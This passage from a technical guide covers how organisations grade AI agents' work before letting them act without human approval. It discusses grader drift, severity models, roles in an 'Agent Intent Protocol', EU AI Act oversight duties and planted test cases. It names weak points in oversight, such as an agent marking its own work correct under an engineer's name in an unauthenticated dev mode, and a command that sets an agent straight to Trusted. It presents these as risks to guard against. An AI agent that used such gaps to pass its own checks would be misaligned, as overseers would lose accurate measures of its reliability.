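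The index's largest single jump, 0.34 SD, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last release. Zhang and Esposito suggest a delayed effect of the April release, an unlogged change, or a different mix of interviews. Grader B had just joined, so a change in grading standards is also possible. A shift in A's standards alone probably did not cause the jump, because it would have widened the gap between A and B by about 0.34 SD, but the gap narrowed slightly. However, both graders could have become more lenient at the same time, for example after discussing the rubric.

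The candidates changed as well. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for April postings to 44% for August ones. The recordings include no information about the candidate or the job, so Zhang and Esposito could not adjust for these changes.

The model also doesn't show whose standard is right. It places every score on A's scale, so if A is too lenient, the adjusted index is too. The paper is preliminary and covers one product, and almost all its evidence about severity comes from two graders.

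### Evidence from outside the grading room

Support tickets come from candidates, who do not use the rubric, so a change in the graders' standards cannot directly affect the tickets. Between 5 May and 17 September, complaints about interviews stayed roughly level while interviews and general technical complaints increased. Interview complaints fell by about 10% a month relative to technical complaints, and by about 7% a month relative to the number of interviews.

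This supports the adjusted index over the flat raw average, and it is the study's best evidence that shared grader drift is not the whole explanation. It cannot confirm how large the improvement was. Many people who have a bad interview never complain, and August's candidates may have been more or less inclined to complain than May's. Both series also moved fairly steadily in one direction, so their agreement could be a coincidence. The ticket records begin in May, too late to check the rise in critical failures that spring.

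### How long a score stays current

Even an accurate score describes the system only as it was when people graded it. Zhang and Esposito estimated how far the interviewer's index moved between batches when the firm had logged no release. The typical movement in one week was 0.086 SD. If such movements are independent, their variances add up, so after h weeks without grading:

uncertainty² = uncertainty² at the last batch + 0.086² × h

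The published figures imply that the first term on the right was about 0.003. After five weeks, the total is 0.003 + 0.037 = 0.040, so the uncertainty is 0.20 SD, which equals the largest change the index showed around any release. After about five weeks without grading, the firm could no longer have told whether a change that large had happened.

The five-week estimate is rough. Its 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks because 14 batches contain little information about the rate of movement. The index also moved mainly in a few steps, and without the late-May jump, the remaining batches are consistent with no unexplained movement. If the graders caused that jump, the estimate partly measures change in their grading.

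The result still matters for any gate that continues to rely on an old score. An operator cannot confirm from its own release log that a system has stayed the same, because settings outside the log may change and a vendor may update a model without renaming it. An operator with regular batches can repeat the calculation with its own data.

### Graders who change within a session

Some graders lose accuracy within an hour or two, and others keep it. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for such changes in a public set of image labels, for which 2,571 paid workers had each named the object in 200 small photographs. The researchers compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images and the second 100.

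Eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Chance could explain a few of these drops, but others show a clear pattern. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to around 15% accuracy for some 20 images and then recovered. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images were not the cause. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks scattered through the session, so passing a few such checks did not guarantee steady work.

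The other 99% of workers did not lose that much. But naming an object in a photograph takes far less effort than checking an agent's diagnosis. Mou and colleagues also cite a mammography workshop in which the share of healthy cases that 197 radiologists correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

Finding out whether a grader has become stricter or more lenient requires having the same work graded at different times, because a lower share of correct verdicts does not show which has happened. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) uses data that allow this comparison, from a practical exam for third-year medical students at Keele University. Examiners watched students perform clinical tasks and gave each performance between 6 and 27 points. Between live students, they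 also scored videos of earlier performances. Some examiners saw a given video among their first eight performances, and others saw it later.

The 38 examiners gave the videos 157 scores, which averaged 19.9 points early in the sequence and 18.6 late. The performances were identical, so the students cannot have caused the difference. The effect was small, about a third of a standard deviation, but nearly a quarter of all performances in the exam were close enough to a grade boundary that 1.3 points could change the grade.

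The finding is tentative, because Yeates and colleagues found no significant drift when they analysed all the exam scores together, and because the examiners could see which performances were videos. Yeates and colleagues suggest that the large differences between live students may have hidden a small effect in that analysis, which is a good reason to use identical cases when looking for drift.

Earlier studies of such exams disagree even on the direction of drift. In one, scores rose by 0.88% with each station, and in another they fell by 0.14%. A third found no general drift, only a decline at one station out of 12. An operator therefore cannot apply a standard correction for fatigue, such as adding a point to every score given after lunch. Randomizing the order of the work is safer, because any drift within a session then affects good and bad work alike, and every agent the grader marks.

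### Graders who change over weeks

Random order within a session does not protect against changes that build up over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, measured with a variant of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last.

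Over the same period, the students' average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. The growth was clear for two students and weak for the third. All three had become faster, with the typical time per tweet falling from about 20 seconds to under 9, but speed did not predict which tweets they disagreed on. Agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

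Agreement depended much more on timing. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to a shared working context and suggest that graders finish each batch within a fixed period. That may help, but students who label the same tweet within a minute of each other may also be sitting in the same room. If they talked, the 0.98 does not measure independent agreement. The later batches also ran into deadlines and exams, so it is unclear whether the delay itself lowered agreement or busy students took less care.

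Runs of identical verdicts at a trust gate need particularly careful interpretation, because runs of passes get longer when an agent improves, even if the grader reads every word. If a grader passes a share m of the work and the cases come in random order, the average run of passes is 1 / (1 − m) verdicts long, or about 6 at a pass rate of 0.83, 14 at 0.93 and 33 at 0.97. Runs suggest that the grader is grading out of habit only when they are much longer than expected from the grader's own pass rate.

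### Models in which severity can change

Educational testing has a standard tool for graders of different severity, the many-facet Rasch model. It is similar to Zhang and Esposito's model but works with the chance of each verdict, so it suits pass or fail grading better. Without its scaling constant, the version for two verdicts and a single task is:

log of the odds of a pass = quality of the work − severity of the grader

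In this model, a higher severity means a stricter grader. If an average grader would pass a piece of work 90% of the time, a grader whose severity is one unit higher would pass it 77% of the time. Strictness matters most for borderline work, where the right verdict is least obvious and the same difference lowers the chance of a pass from 50% to 27%. The model can also handle "partial" verdicts by including further terms for each step up the scale.

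The basic model gives each grader a single severity for the whole period. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes extensions that drop this assumption. The simplest adds one term per period for the average severity of all graders, but it cannot show which graders changed. Others estimate a separate severity for every grader in every period, which requires a lot of data because each estimate uses only that period's verdicts.

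Uto's own version assumes that a grader's severity this week is probably close to last week's. It also estimates how much each grader's severity tends to change, so a steady grader gets a value near zero. Both features match earlier research Uto cites, in which some graders stay stable and those who drift tend to do so gradually.

Uto tested the idea on simulated grades, where graders' starting severities had a standard deviation of 1. The typical error in the severity estimates fell from 0.40 to 0.28 when two graders marked each case, and from 0.24 to 0.17 when every grader marked every case. The error fell most where verdicts were scarce, as they usually are in an organisation whose graders are a few busy engineers. The simulated graders behaved as the model assumes, so the test conditions were favourable.

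With little data, the analyst's assumptions about how much graders drift influence the result. When Uto assumed almost no drift, the model smoothed out real changes. With a vague assumption, steady graders appeared to fluctuate. An analyst should therefore try several assumptions before concluding that a grader has drifted.

A single severity figure also describes the hurried grader badly. Compared with the careful grader, the hurried grader's log-odds of passing work are about 1.1 higher when the work is correct and 3.3 higher when it is incorrect. If a model fits only one difference in strictness, the estimate will fall between those figures and understate how much bad work gets through. The model needs a separate term for how well each grader tells good work from bad.

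More elaborate models do not solve the problem of shared drift either, because if all the work is new each month, better work and more lenient grading can produce the same verdicts.

### When graders revise the criteria

Graders often work out what they consider correct only after seeing several cases, which researchers call criteria drift. An engineer might at first grade a request "partial" if it names the right machine pool but misses a second one, then switch to "incorrect" after seeing what the omission can cause. The new standard may well be better, and the score is misleading only if it mixes verdicts from both.

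In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers marked 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. One of them reported that reading so many examples, forming ideas about them and getting tired had changed what they noticed. To guard against this drift, the team checked which results also held in the first of the two batches each person labelled.

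The team also gave each annotator 40 items from early in a batch again later, under new identifiers, and the annotator relabelled them without knowing they were repeats. Hidden repeats like these compare a person's later labels with their own earlier ones. In a later, separate set, one annotator gave ten repeated items the same label both times. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and even someone who changes a quarter of their labels would repeat all ten about 6% of the time.

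Zamaraeva and colleagues also kept some older papers, which rarely contained annoying uses, in the second batch because how common a category is in a sample can affect how readily people apply it. A trust gate cannot control its mix of examples in this way, so graders may change what they count as an error as an agent improves.

A rubric can also miss something important. In a test version of Zhang and Esposito's interviewer, the overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 within weeks, while scores on the nine-part checklist barely moved. Engineers were working on how the system reconnects dropped calls at about that time, so the drop probably reflected a real fault. But one grader had scored nearly all of these recordings, so a change in that person's expectations may have contributed. Keeping an overall rating alongside the checklist at least lets the operator see when the two diverge.

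When the criteria need to change, the operator should give the new rubric a version number and have graders re-mark a random sample of old cases under it. Suppose they pass 90 of 100 old cases under the old version and 84 under the new one. The new rubric then lowers the pass rate by about 6 points, although with 100 cases the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. A drop in the agent's score from 0.93 to 0.87 when the new version takes effect is therefore not evidence that the agent has become worse.

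### A procedure for finding the cause

The operator has to arrange most of the necessary comparisons before the score moves.

1. In every batch, software assigns the work to graders at random and gives some cases to two people. At least one grader works on each batch, and a new grader overlaps with the old ones before any of them leave.
2. Each grader receives some of their own earlier cases again, unannounced and mixed in with new work.
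3. All graders periodically mark a fixed set of reference cases, which stays the same from one period to the next.
4. The analyst estimates the effect of each grader, and only then looks at the trend in the system's score.

For the fourth step, Zhang and Esposito used an ordinary regression with one term for each batch and one for each grader. A small team can start by plotting the scores each grader gives as a separate line. If the hurried grader joins the careful one, the combined score for the 0.85 agent rises to 0.88, but both individual lines stay flat. If no grader worked both before and after the change of staff, the operator has no basis for claiming a trend.

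Hidden repeats need a saved copy of whatever the grader saw the first time. In Agent Intent Protocol, that would include the cluster's metrics at the time of the request, since the current metrics may be different a month later. Repeats should also come some weeks after the original, so that the grader is less likely to remember the case.

Most of a good agent's work is correct, so a random sample of 40 cases to repeat contains few errors and is a weak test of whether the grader still catches them. It is better to add bad cases chosen using someone else's verdicts. If the operator picks cases that the grader previously marked as failures, some of those verdicts will have been slips, and the grader will seem more lenient after correcting them. Assuming independent errors, the careful grader would pass about 19% of such cases on a second look without any drift.

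Hidden repeats and reference cases can reveal drift shared by all graders, because the work being graded stays the same. With reference cases, all graders also mark the same work, so the operator can compare them. The videos in the Keele exam worked as reference cases within a single session. Unlike a planted case, a reference case does not need a known answer, although one case can serve as both. If the pass rate on the reference set rises from 80% to 88% over six months, the graders have probably become more lenient, whether or not 80% was right.

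Together, the checks point to different causes:

| Cause of the moving score | Each grader's own line | Hidden repeats | Reference cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system or its work changed | All lines move | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts stay the same |
| The mix of graders changed | Lines stay flat | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts stay the same |
| One grader's standard changed | One line moves | That grader's verdicts change | That grader's verdicts change |
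| The rubric's meaning changed for everyone | All lines move | Most graders' verdicts change in the same direction | Most graders' verdicts change in the same direction |

In practice, two causes can act at once, and small samples can miss a modest change. The table also cannot distinguish a better system from easier requests, so the operator should record the type of each request and compare scores within types. A log of releases also helps if the operator checks dates on which scores should not have changed. Zhang and Esposito checked 23 April, when the vendor launched a new model that the interviewer did not use, and found that the index moved by only 0.02 SD.

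Reference cases lose their value once graders recognise them. A grader who remembers last quarter's verdict will repeat it and appear consistent, even if their standards have drifted. Replacing a few cases each quarter limits this, as long as enough old cases remain to compare one quarter with the next.

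## Deciding who may grade

An operator can adjust a score for a grader's severity only if they know who gave each verdict. In the study of the AI interviewer, one grader's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below the other's, a difference that would have stayed hidden if anyone could have entered scores under any name. The usual safeguard is role-based restriction, in which the software accepts verdicts only from users who have proved their identity (authentication) and hold the role of grader.

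### Roles in the Agent Intent Protocol

Agent Intent Protocol's *Gateway API Reference* defines three roles:

| Role | Main permissions |
|---|---|
| Agent | Submit requests and report when its own action starts and finishes |
| Reviewer | Approve or deny requests, record verdicts, and trigger a fresh calculation of accuracy |
| Admin | Set the graduation policy, the floors and ceilings, and the safety policy |

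Graders have no separate role, so anyone who may approve an action may also grade the work behind it. The approver role covers every request the gateway handles, so someone who understands machine pools may also grade a database change.

According to Agent Intent Protocol's *Production Hardening*, whoever installs the system assigns these roles by listing accounts or by naming a group from the organisation's login service, such as the leads of the engineering team. If they name a group, whoever manages its membership also decides who may grade, perhaps without knowing it.

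None of this applies until the operator turns authentication on. Agent Intent Protocol's *Dev Mode* describes the default installation, which has no authentication or authorisation checks. The gateway instead identifies callers by a name in the request's header, which they can type in themselves. By default, only programs inside the cluster can reach the gateway, but agents often run there. An agent could therefore mark its own work correct under an engineer's name. The developers intend this mode for trying out the software and warn against using it in production.

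Even with authentication on, the record may not identify a person. Agent Intent Protocol's *OIDC Authentication with Keycloak* sets up logins with Keycloak, an open-source identity server. The gateway reads the caller's identity from a field that holds the name of the client application. This works in the guide's example, where every account is its own application. But if ten engineers sign in through one shared web page, all their verdicts would be recorded under the same name. An operator should have two people each grade a test request and check that two different names appear in the record.

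### Who approved and who graded

AIP stores the approver's name and the grader's name in separate fields. In its example, Sarah, an on-call engineer, approves a larger machine pool at 02:17 during an incident, and Alex, a senior engineer, grades the agent's diagnosis on Monday morning.

Sarah has to decide quickly whether the cluster needs more machines, while Alex judges only the agent's explanation, and no action is waiting for the answer. Agent Intent Protocol keeps two records because of this difference. An agent whose actions people often approve may still be poor at diagnosis. The records also show who let the change through, in case it later causes an outage, and who vouched for the agent's reasoning, in case someone questions its promotion.

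Waiting until Monday also has a drawback, because Alex may know by then how the incident ended. Knowing the outcome helps to expose a false alarm, but it can make a wrong diagnosis look right because the extra machines happened to help.

The software records the approval and the grade separately but lets one person give both. If Sarah grades a request she approved, she has a reason to be generous, because "incorrect" would mean that she approved a change on a mistaken diagnosis. An operator can use the two fields to check for this bias by comparing, among approved requests, how often graders pass their own approvals with how often they pass a colleague's. If software assigned the grading at random and people pass their own approvals noticeably more often, they should stop grading requests they approved.

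### The case for restricting the role

A few bad verdicts can be enough to promote an agent. Suppose an agent has a true accuracy of 0.85 and needs 46 passes on the 50 requests in AIP's window to reach the Trusted level. If the careful grader marks all 50, the agent has about a 6% chance of reaching it. If the agent's owner grades ten of the 50 and passes them all, the chance rises to about 17%. If the owner grades and passes half of them, it is about 59%.

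Even an honest owner can grade an agent too generously. Someone who spent months building it knows what it was trying to do and may read a vague diagnosis as the right one. An unqualified grader with no stake in the result can make the same mistake, because a person who cannot tell a full machine pool from a faulty one has little to judge by except how convincing the agent sounds.

Restriction keeps both of these people out. It also stops the agent from grading itself, unless the agent's account holds the reviewer role. AIP bars reviewers from approving their own requests, but its guide describes no such rule for verdicts. Such a rule would compare accounts, so it would not stop an owner who also has a reviewer account.

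When the gateway fills in the grader's name from an authenticated login, graders cannot impersonate each other and someone can ask them to explain a verdict. Every check in the previous sections also depends on reliable names. Without them, an operator cannot compare two graders' severity, send a grader their own earlier cases or notice that one person's review times have dropped sharply. This is the strongest argument for restricting who may grade, because even if the people with the role turn out to be poor graders, the operator can find out who they are.

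The operator can then revoke the role. Keycloak's login tokens expire after five minutes by default, so a disabled account soon loses access. The grader's old verdicts are a bigger problem, because they stay in the window until 50 newer ones replace them. If the grader lost the role for carelessness, someone else should re-mark those cases, starting with the passes.

Spotting careless graders requires keeping their verdicts, since a pattern of carelessness may take longer than a month to show. The example settings in AIP's hardening guide turn on automatic clean-up with a limit of 720 hours (30 days), so an operator who copies them should export the verdicts before the clean-up deletes them.

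### Competence and independence

Restricting who may grade can serve two aims. Role assignment gives the grading to people who are able to judge the work, and role separation keeps it away from people who gain or lose by the result. The agent's developer may be the most competent judge in the organization but also the least independent, while an accountant there may have no stake in the result but not understand the metrics.

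A grader's stake in the verdict is not always obvious. An on-call engineer has a reason to pass the agent's work because they will sleep better once it can act alone. A colleague who expects the agent to take over their job has a reason to fail it. A manager who promised to automate half of all requests by December wants the agent promoted for reasons unrelated to any single request.

A small team may have nobody who is both competent and independent. The operator can then let the insiders do most of the grading and have someone from another team regrade a random sample. If the insiders pass 93% of the sample and the outsider passes 83%, either the insiders are too generous or the outsider does not understand the work. They can usually find out which by discussing the cases they graded differently.

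### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026.

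*Article 26*, on the European Commission's page, requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, where those logs are under their control. If an operator's verdicts are part of those logs, it could not delete them after 30 days without keeping a copy.

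These duties do not apply yet. The amending law that postponed them is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028. The business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties, and employment screening and critical infrastructure among the Annex III areas.

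Neither article mentions graders, verdicts or accuracy scores. Whether the rules apply to a grader depends first on whether the AI system is high-risk. The AI interviewer from the previous section would probably count as high-risk if it screened applicants in Europe. An agent that adds machines to a company's pool would not count merely because engineers call the machines infrastructure.

Whether the competence rule applies then depends on what the grader does. A grader who marks an Observer's proposals, none of which are carried out, is testing the system more than overseeing its use. At AIP's Trusted level, where no person approves actions, the organisation may rely on the grader's verdict to detect faults. The grader is then arguably doing part of the monitoring that Article 14 describes, and the competence rule should apply. This is an interpretation, and a regulator or court could read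 the text more narrowly.

An organisation could comply with the Act and still have poor graders. The Act does not set a maximum error rate or require a test of whether overseers notice mistakes, and overseers who know about automation bias may still be swayed by it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for police and border work, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An operator could apply the same rule to a gate by counting work as correct only if two graders independently pass it. With two hurried graders, the 0.85 agent's average score would then fall from 0.93 to 0.89, below the Trusted threshold. But even an agent with a true accuracy of 0.95 would average only 0.89 with two careful graders, so an operator who adopts the rule also has to lower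 the threshold.

### Whether qualified people grade better

The best evidence for choosing experienced graders comes from the mammogram experiment described earlier. Experience hardly mattered when the suggested rating was correct, but when it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Good graders matter in a trust gate because they can catch the AI system's errors. An operator who compared the two groups on an accurate AI system's work would see almost no difference between them.

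The very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so a strict entry requirement does not remove the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which expert users also relied too much on AI, especially just outside their own field. For example, an experienced programmer may supervise an agent that writes in a language the programmer does not know. A job title is therefore a poor basis for choosing graders. AIP lets an agent label each request with a type, such as a machine pool at capacity. An operator could use the label to send requests to graders who know that kind of fault, though someone has to check that the agent labels requests correctly.

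Technical qualifications may not matter much for grading some work. In Yan's study, people without a software background blocked most of a simulated assistant's overreach, and deciding whether a person would want their travel plans announced in public takes no knowledge of software. Qualifications matter more for grading a diagnosis of a Kubernetes fault. In Senja and colleagues' study, it took an on-call engineer to find the mistakes that both raters had made.

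Professional training does not give graders a common standard. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses disagreed widely even after a joint training session, and the engineers who reviewed mining-truck failures also disagreed. Training graders in the particular rubric and testing them on it might improve consistency more than hiring people with better credentials.

### Certification and how long it lasts

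In 2000, Ontario required about 120 children's mental health organisations to rate their clients on the Child and Adolescent Functional Assessment Scale. A practitioner rates a child on eight scales, such as behaviour at school or self-harm, and scores the impairment on each as 0, 10, 20 or 30. The scores informed decisions, as graders' verdicts on an AI system do, so the province wanted every rater to apply the same standard.

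*Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012) followed raters after their training. Each had attended a two-day workshop, practised on six written cases and then scored ten more alone. To qualify, a rater had to match the reference score for each scale in at least eight of the ten cases. The reference scores came from the scale's developer and a child psychiatrist. The raters scored ten new cases after one year and another ten after three.

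For raters trained by the central team, the average correlation between their total scores and the reference totals was 0.990 at first, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three. The lowest of the 48 correlations that Barwick and colleagues calculated for individual scales was 0.885. Raters trained in-house by their own colleagues did about as well, even though training by the central team cost 15 times as much. An organisation that wants to certify its own graders may therefore not need outside trainers.

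A few scales did drift. Among the raters trained in-house, the correlation for self-harm fell from 0.998 to 0.953 over three years. Barwick and colleagues suggest that raters may have become less familiar with scales on which they saw few affected children. If so, graders could also become worse at spotting an agent's rarest faults, which may be the most serious.

There are several reasons not to read this as proof that a grader's certificate is good for three years:

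- Many raters were missing by the end. Of the 315 in the centrally trained group, 193 took the three-year test, and of the 140 trained in-house, only 32 did. The weaker raters may have been more likely to leave.
- The raters scored written cases, and they knew it was a test. Barwick and colleagues cite earlier work that found a reliability of 0.90 on such cases but 0.66 on real case data.
- A correlation cannot detect a uniform change in severity. If the reference scores are 0, 10 and 20 and a rater gives 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every score is wrong.

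The Ontario raters also kept working with children. A grader may lose that kind of practice because the agent has taken over the work. Mitchell and colleagues point to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are to step in. Engineers who no longer diagnose full machine pools themselves may slowly get worse at judging an agent's diagnoses. Having graders handle some incidents without the agent would help them keep the skill.

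Copying Ontario's pass mark for a trust gate would be a mistake. When there are only two possible verdicts, someone who passed everything would score 80% on a test with eight correct pieces of work and two incorrect ones. With five of each, the hurried grader would still reach eight out of ten about 31% of the time, and about half the time if the operator allowed a second attempt. A separate requirement for the incorrect pieces works better. If graders must catch at least four of the five, the hurried grader qualifies about 9% of the time and the careful grader about 98%.

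Certificates can also lapse without anyone responding. Among the 1,889 Ontario raters outside the study sample, 61% completed the one-year test and 37% the three-year test. Many had presumably changed jobs. In a trust gate, a grader's role should expire with the certificate, so that a grader who misses the test cannot keep adding verdicts to the score.

### Problems that remain with qualified graders

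A login shows which account recorded a verdict but not whether anyone read the work. The hurried grader in the worked examples might do well on a certification test, because people slow down when they know they are being tested. The certificate would then reflect the grader's ability rather than how they grade on a busy day, and the low catch rate among Anthropic's paid testers shows how large that difference could be. The best safeguard is regular tests that graders cannot tell apart from ordinary work, along with the review logs.

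Qualified graders also differ in how strictly they grade, and these differences matter more in a smaller pool. If the other graders are careful, one hurried grader in a pool of ten raises the 0.85 agent's average score from 0.83 to 0.84, while one in a pool of two raises it to 0.88. The operator can measure these differences and correct for them by assigning work at random and having more than one grader score some of it. A written rule for borderline cases can also reduce them.

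Restricting who may grade also gives each grader more work, which can worsen the grading it was meant to improve. Suppose an agent makes 60 requests a day and a careful verdict takes ten minutes. That is ten hours of grading a day, or one hour each if ten engineers share it. If only two senior engineers may grade, each needs five hours a day, and they will probably start to skim.

The operator can avoid this by having software pick ten of the 60 requests at random. Each senior engineer then spends 50 minutes a day on grading, and a window of 50 verdicts fills in five working days. The engineers should not pick the requests themselves, because busy people tend to choose the easy ones. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating the people who oversee agents, which spreads the work but requires more trained graders.

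Two senior engineers who learned the job together may also miss the same faults. The remedy is to use a grader with a different background, but a strict entry requirement can make one harder to find, since people who meet the same requirement tend to have similar training.

Graders may also hand the job to a language model. A grader with 30 requests to review can paste each one into a chatbot and copy the answer, and the record will still show a qualified engineer's name. In AIP's Keycloak guide, the example reviewer is a service account, which is an account for programs, with browser login switched off. Anyone who has its password can fetch a token and approve a request with two commands, so a script could too. The guide is written for local development but is also the recommended starting point for a real installation.

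The effect on the score is hard to predict. A grader who copied verdicts as unreliable as GPT-5.5's in the exam test described earlier (s = 0.84, f = 0.40) would give the 0.85 agent an average score of about 0.77 and a 0.95 agent about 0.82, so neither would be likely to reach the Trusted level. With verdicts from a more lenient model, both could reach it. If the same model runs the agent and supplies the verdicts, it may also accept its own mistakes. The operator would also be correcting the score with error rates measured on a human rather than on the model.

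An operator can bar service accounts from grading and require a personal login, but a person can still log in and copy a chatbot's answer. Asking graders to name the fact that decided a verdict is better at catching careless clicking than copying, because a chatbot can also supply a convincing fact. It may be more realistic to permit models openly and label their verdicts, so that the operator can measure the models' error rates and keep their verdicts apart from human ones. Reducing the workload also removes much of the temptation to copy.

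Whoever assigns the grader role can influence an agent's score without changing any verdict or threshold, because removing a strict grader raises the score. An administrator may do this while meaning well. The team that owns the agent complains only when good work is marked wrong, so an administrator who responds to complaints will gradually remove the strict graders.

The person who chooses graders should not also be responsible for getting the agent promoted. The operator should log every change to the list of graders, with a reason. Before new graders' verdicts count, they should re-mark a sample of old cases so the operator can compare their verdicts with the original ones. If the agent's score rises just after a strict grader leaves, the operator can delay the promotion until that comparison is complete.

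A small organisation may have one platform team that runs the agent, sets the thresholds and assigns the graders. Anyone on that team with direct access to the cluster may be able to raise the agent's level without the graders. For example, Agent Intent Protocol documents a command, intended only for test environments, that manually sets an agent's level to Trusted. The software recalculates the level at the next trigger, but the agent can act as Trusted until then. Restricting who may grade does not stop people with this access from changing the level, so someone outside the team has to review what they do.

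## Testing graders against known answers

Planted cases, which look like ordinary requests but have settled answers, are the most direct way to measure each grader's true-pass rate (s) and false-pass rate (f). A list of approved graders shows who gave each verdict, but not how often each grader is wrong.

### Why ordinary work cannot supply the false-pass rate

We can estimate f, the rate at which a grader passes incorrect work, only from incorrect work, and a good agent produces little of it. An agent with a true accuracy of 0.85 gets about seven or eight of fifty requests wrong. If a grader passes four of eight incorrect results, the best estimate of f is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from 16% to 84%, which is too wide to distinguish a fairly attentive grader from one who hardly reads the work.

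Collecting 60 wrong cases this way would take about 400 requests, or 1,200 if the agent's true accuracy were 0.95. Somebody would also have to re-mark everything to find the wrong cases, because a false pass looks like any other pass in the record.

### Building and planting the cases

1. Collect wrong cases. The best ones are the agent's own past errors, especially those that came to light later because the proposed fix did not work. The operator can also alter a sound request, for example by changing which machine pool the agent blames, or run the agent on a test cluster with a deliberate fault.
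2. Collect about as many right cases. Without them, a grader who failed everything would get a perfect result.
3. Settle the answers. Two people who will not take the test mark each case independently, and the operator drops any case on which they differ.
4. Save everything a grader would normally see, including the metrics from the time of the request.
5. Have software slip the cases into the graders' queues at random. Nothing in a planted case may be able to run, whatever the grader clicks.
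6. Count the results separately for each grader and each type of work. The estimate of f is the number of wrong cases passed divided by the number shown, and s is the same fraction for right cases.

The software must also exclude these verdicts from the agent's score. If ten of the 50 verdicts in a window were on planted errors, the careful grader (s = 0.97, f = 0.05) would give the 0.85 agent an average of 0.68 instead of 0.83.

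The separate counts matter because a grader can be good at one kind of work and poor at another. A grader who passes 2 of 30 wrong machine-pool requests and 16 of 30 wrong database changes has a combined f of 0.30, which doesn't accurately describe their grading of either kind. Exam boards in England already judge examiners separately on each question. They plant "seeds", answers that senior examiners have marked in advance. According to *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018), a blog post by the exams regulator Ofqual, an examiner who strays too far from the agreed mark on a seed must temporarily stop marking that question but may continue with others.

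### How many cases to plant

A test with 60 wrong cases can estimate f, the fraction of wrong cases that a grader passes. If the grader catches all 60, f is probably below 0.05, because a grader with an f of 0.05 would catch all 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). If the grader passes 36 of the 60, the estimate of f is 0.60, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60), or about 0.12.

| Wrong cases shown | Upper limit on f if the grader catches them all (95% confidence) | Margin of error if f is about 0.60 |
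|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | ± 0.34 |
| 20 | 14% | ± 0.21 |
| 60 | 5% | ± 0.12 |
| 150 | 2% | ± 0.08 |

Sixty cases are easily enough to tell the careful grader from the hurried one (s = 0.99, f = 0.60), but too few to measure either precisely. The careful grader will miss about three, which gives a confidence interval of 1% to 14% for the miss rate.

A much smaller test can still expose an extremely unreliable grader. According to WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*, examiners for this Welsh exam board mark eight seeds for each question. If a trust gate's graders each received eight wrong requests, the hurried grader would have less than one chance in a thousand of catching them all, but a grader who passes 20% of bad work would catch all eight 17% of the time.

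An operator needs a similar number of right cases. At a true accuracy of 0.85, the agent has nearly six times as much right work as wrong, so an error in the estimate of s shifts the corrected score nearly six times as much as an equal error in f.

### What this costs a small team

Suppose two senior engineers each grade five requests a day, at ten minutes per request. A test set of 60 wrong and 60 right cases would add 20 hours of grading per engineer. Building the set would take another 60 hours at half an hour per case, and having two people settle the answers would take 40. The total is 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks for one person. A third grader could use the same set and would add only 20 hours, but a second type of work would need its own cases.

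The planting rate determines how long the test lasts. If 5% of the cases in the queue are planted, each engineer sees little more than one planted case a week and needs about 21 months to finish. If 20% are planted, the test takes 19 weeks and adds an hour a week to each engineer's work.

A team without the resources for this could start with 20 wrong and 20 right cases, and look more closely at any grader who passes four or more of the wrong ones. The hurried grader would almost certainly pass that many, while the careful grader would do so less than 2% of the time.

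### What planted cases have detected elsewhere

Examination marking has by far the largest records. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.2 million markings of seeds from summer 2017, when seeds typically made up about 5% of an examiner's work. They estimated how likely a candidate was to receive the "definitive" grade, the one senior examiners' marks would produce. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Some of the shortfall in the English qualification reflects legitimate differences of opinion, since the exam boards record only one right mark per answer.

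*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center tests its own analysts with whole fake cases, sending the evidence under invented names through the police property room. Analysts completed 901 such cases between 2015 and 2018, all satisfactorily. That result is weaker evidence about human judgement than it seems, because analysts rely heavily on instruments to test blood and drugs. In fingerprint processing, a case that yielded no prints still counted as satisfactory if the analyst had used the right sequence of techniques.

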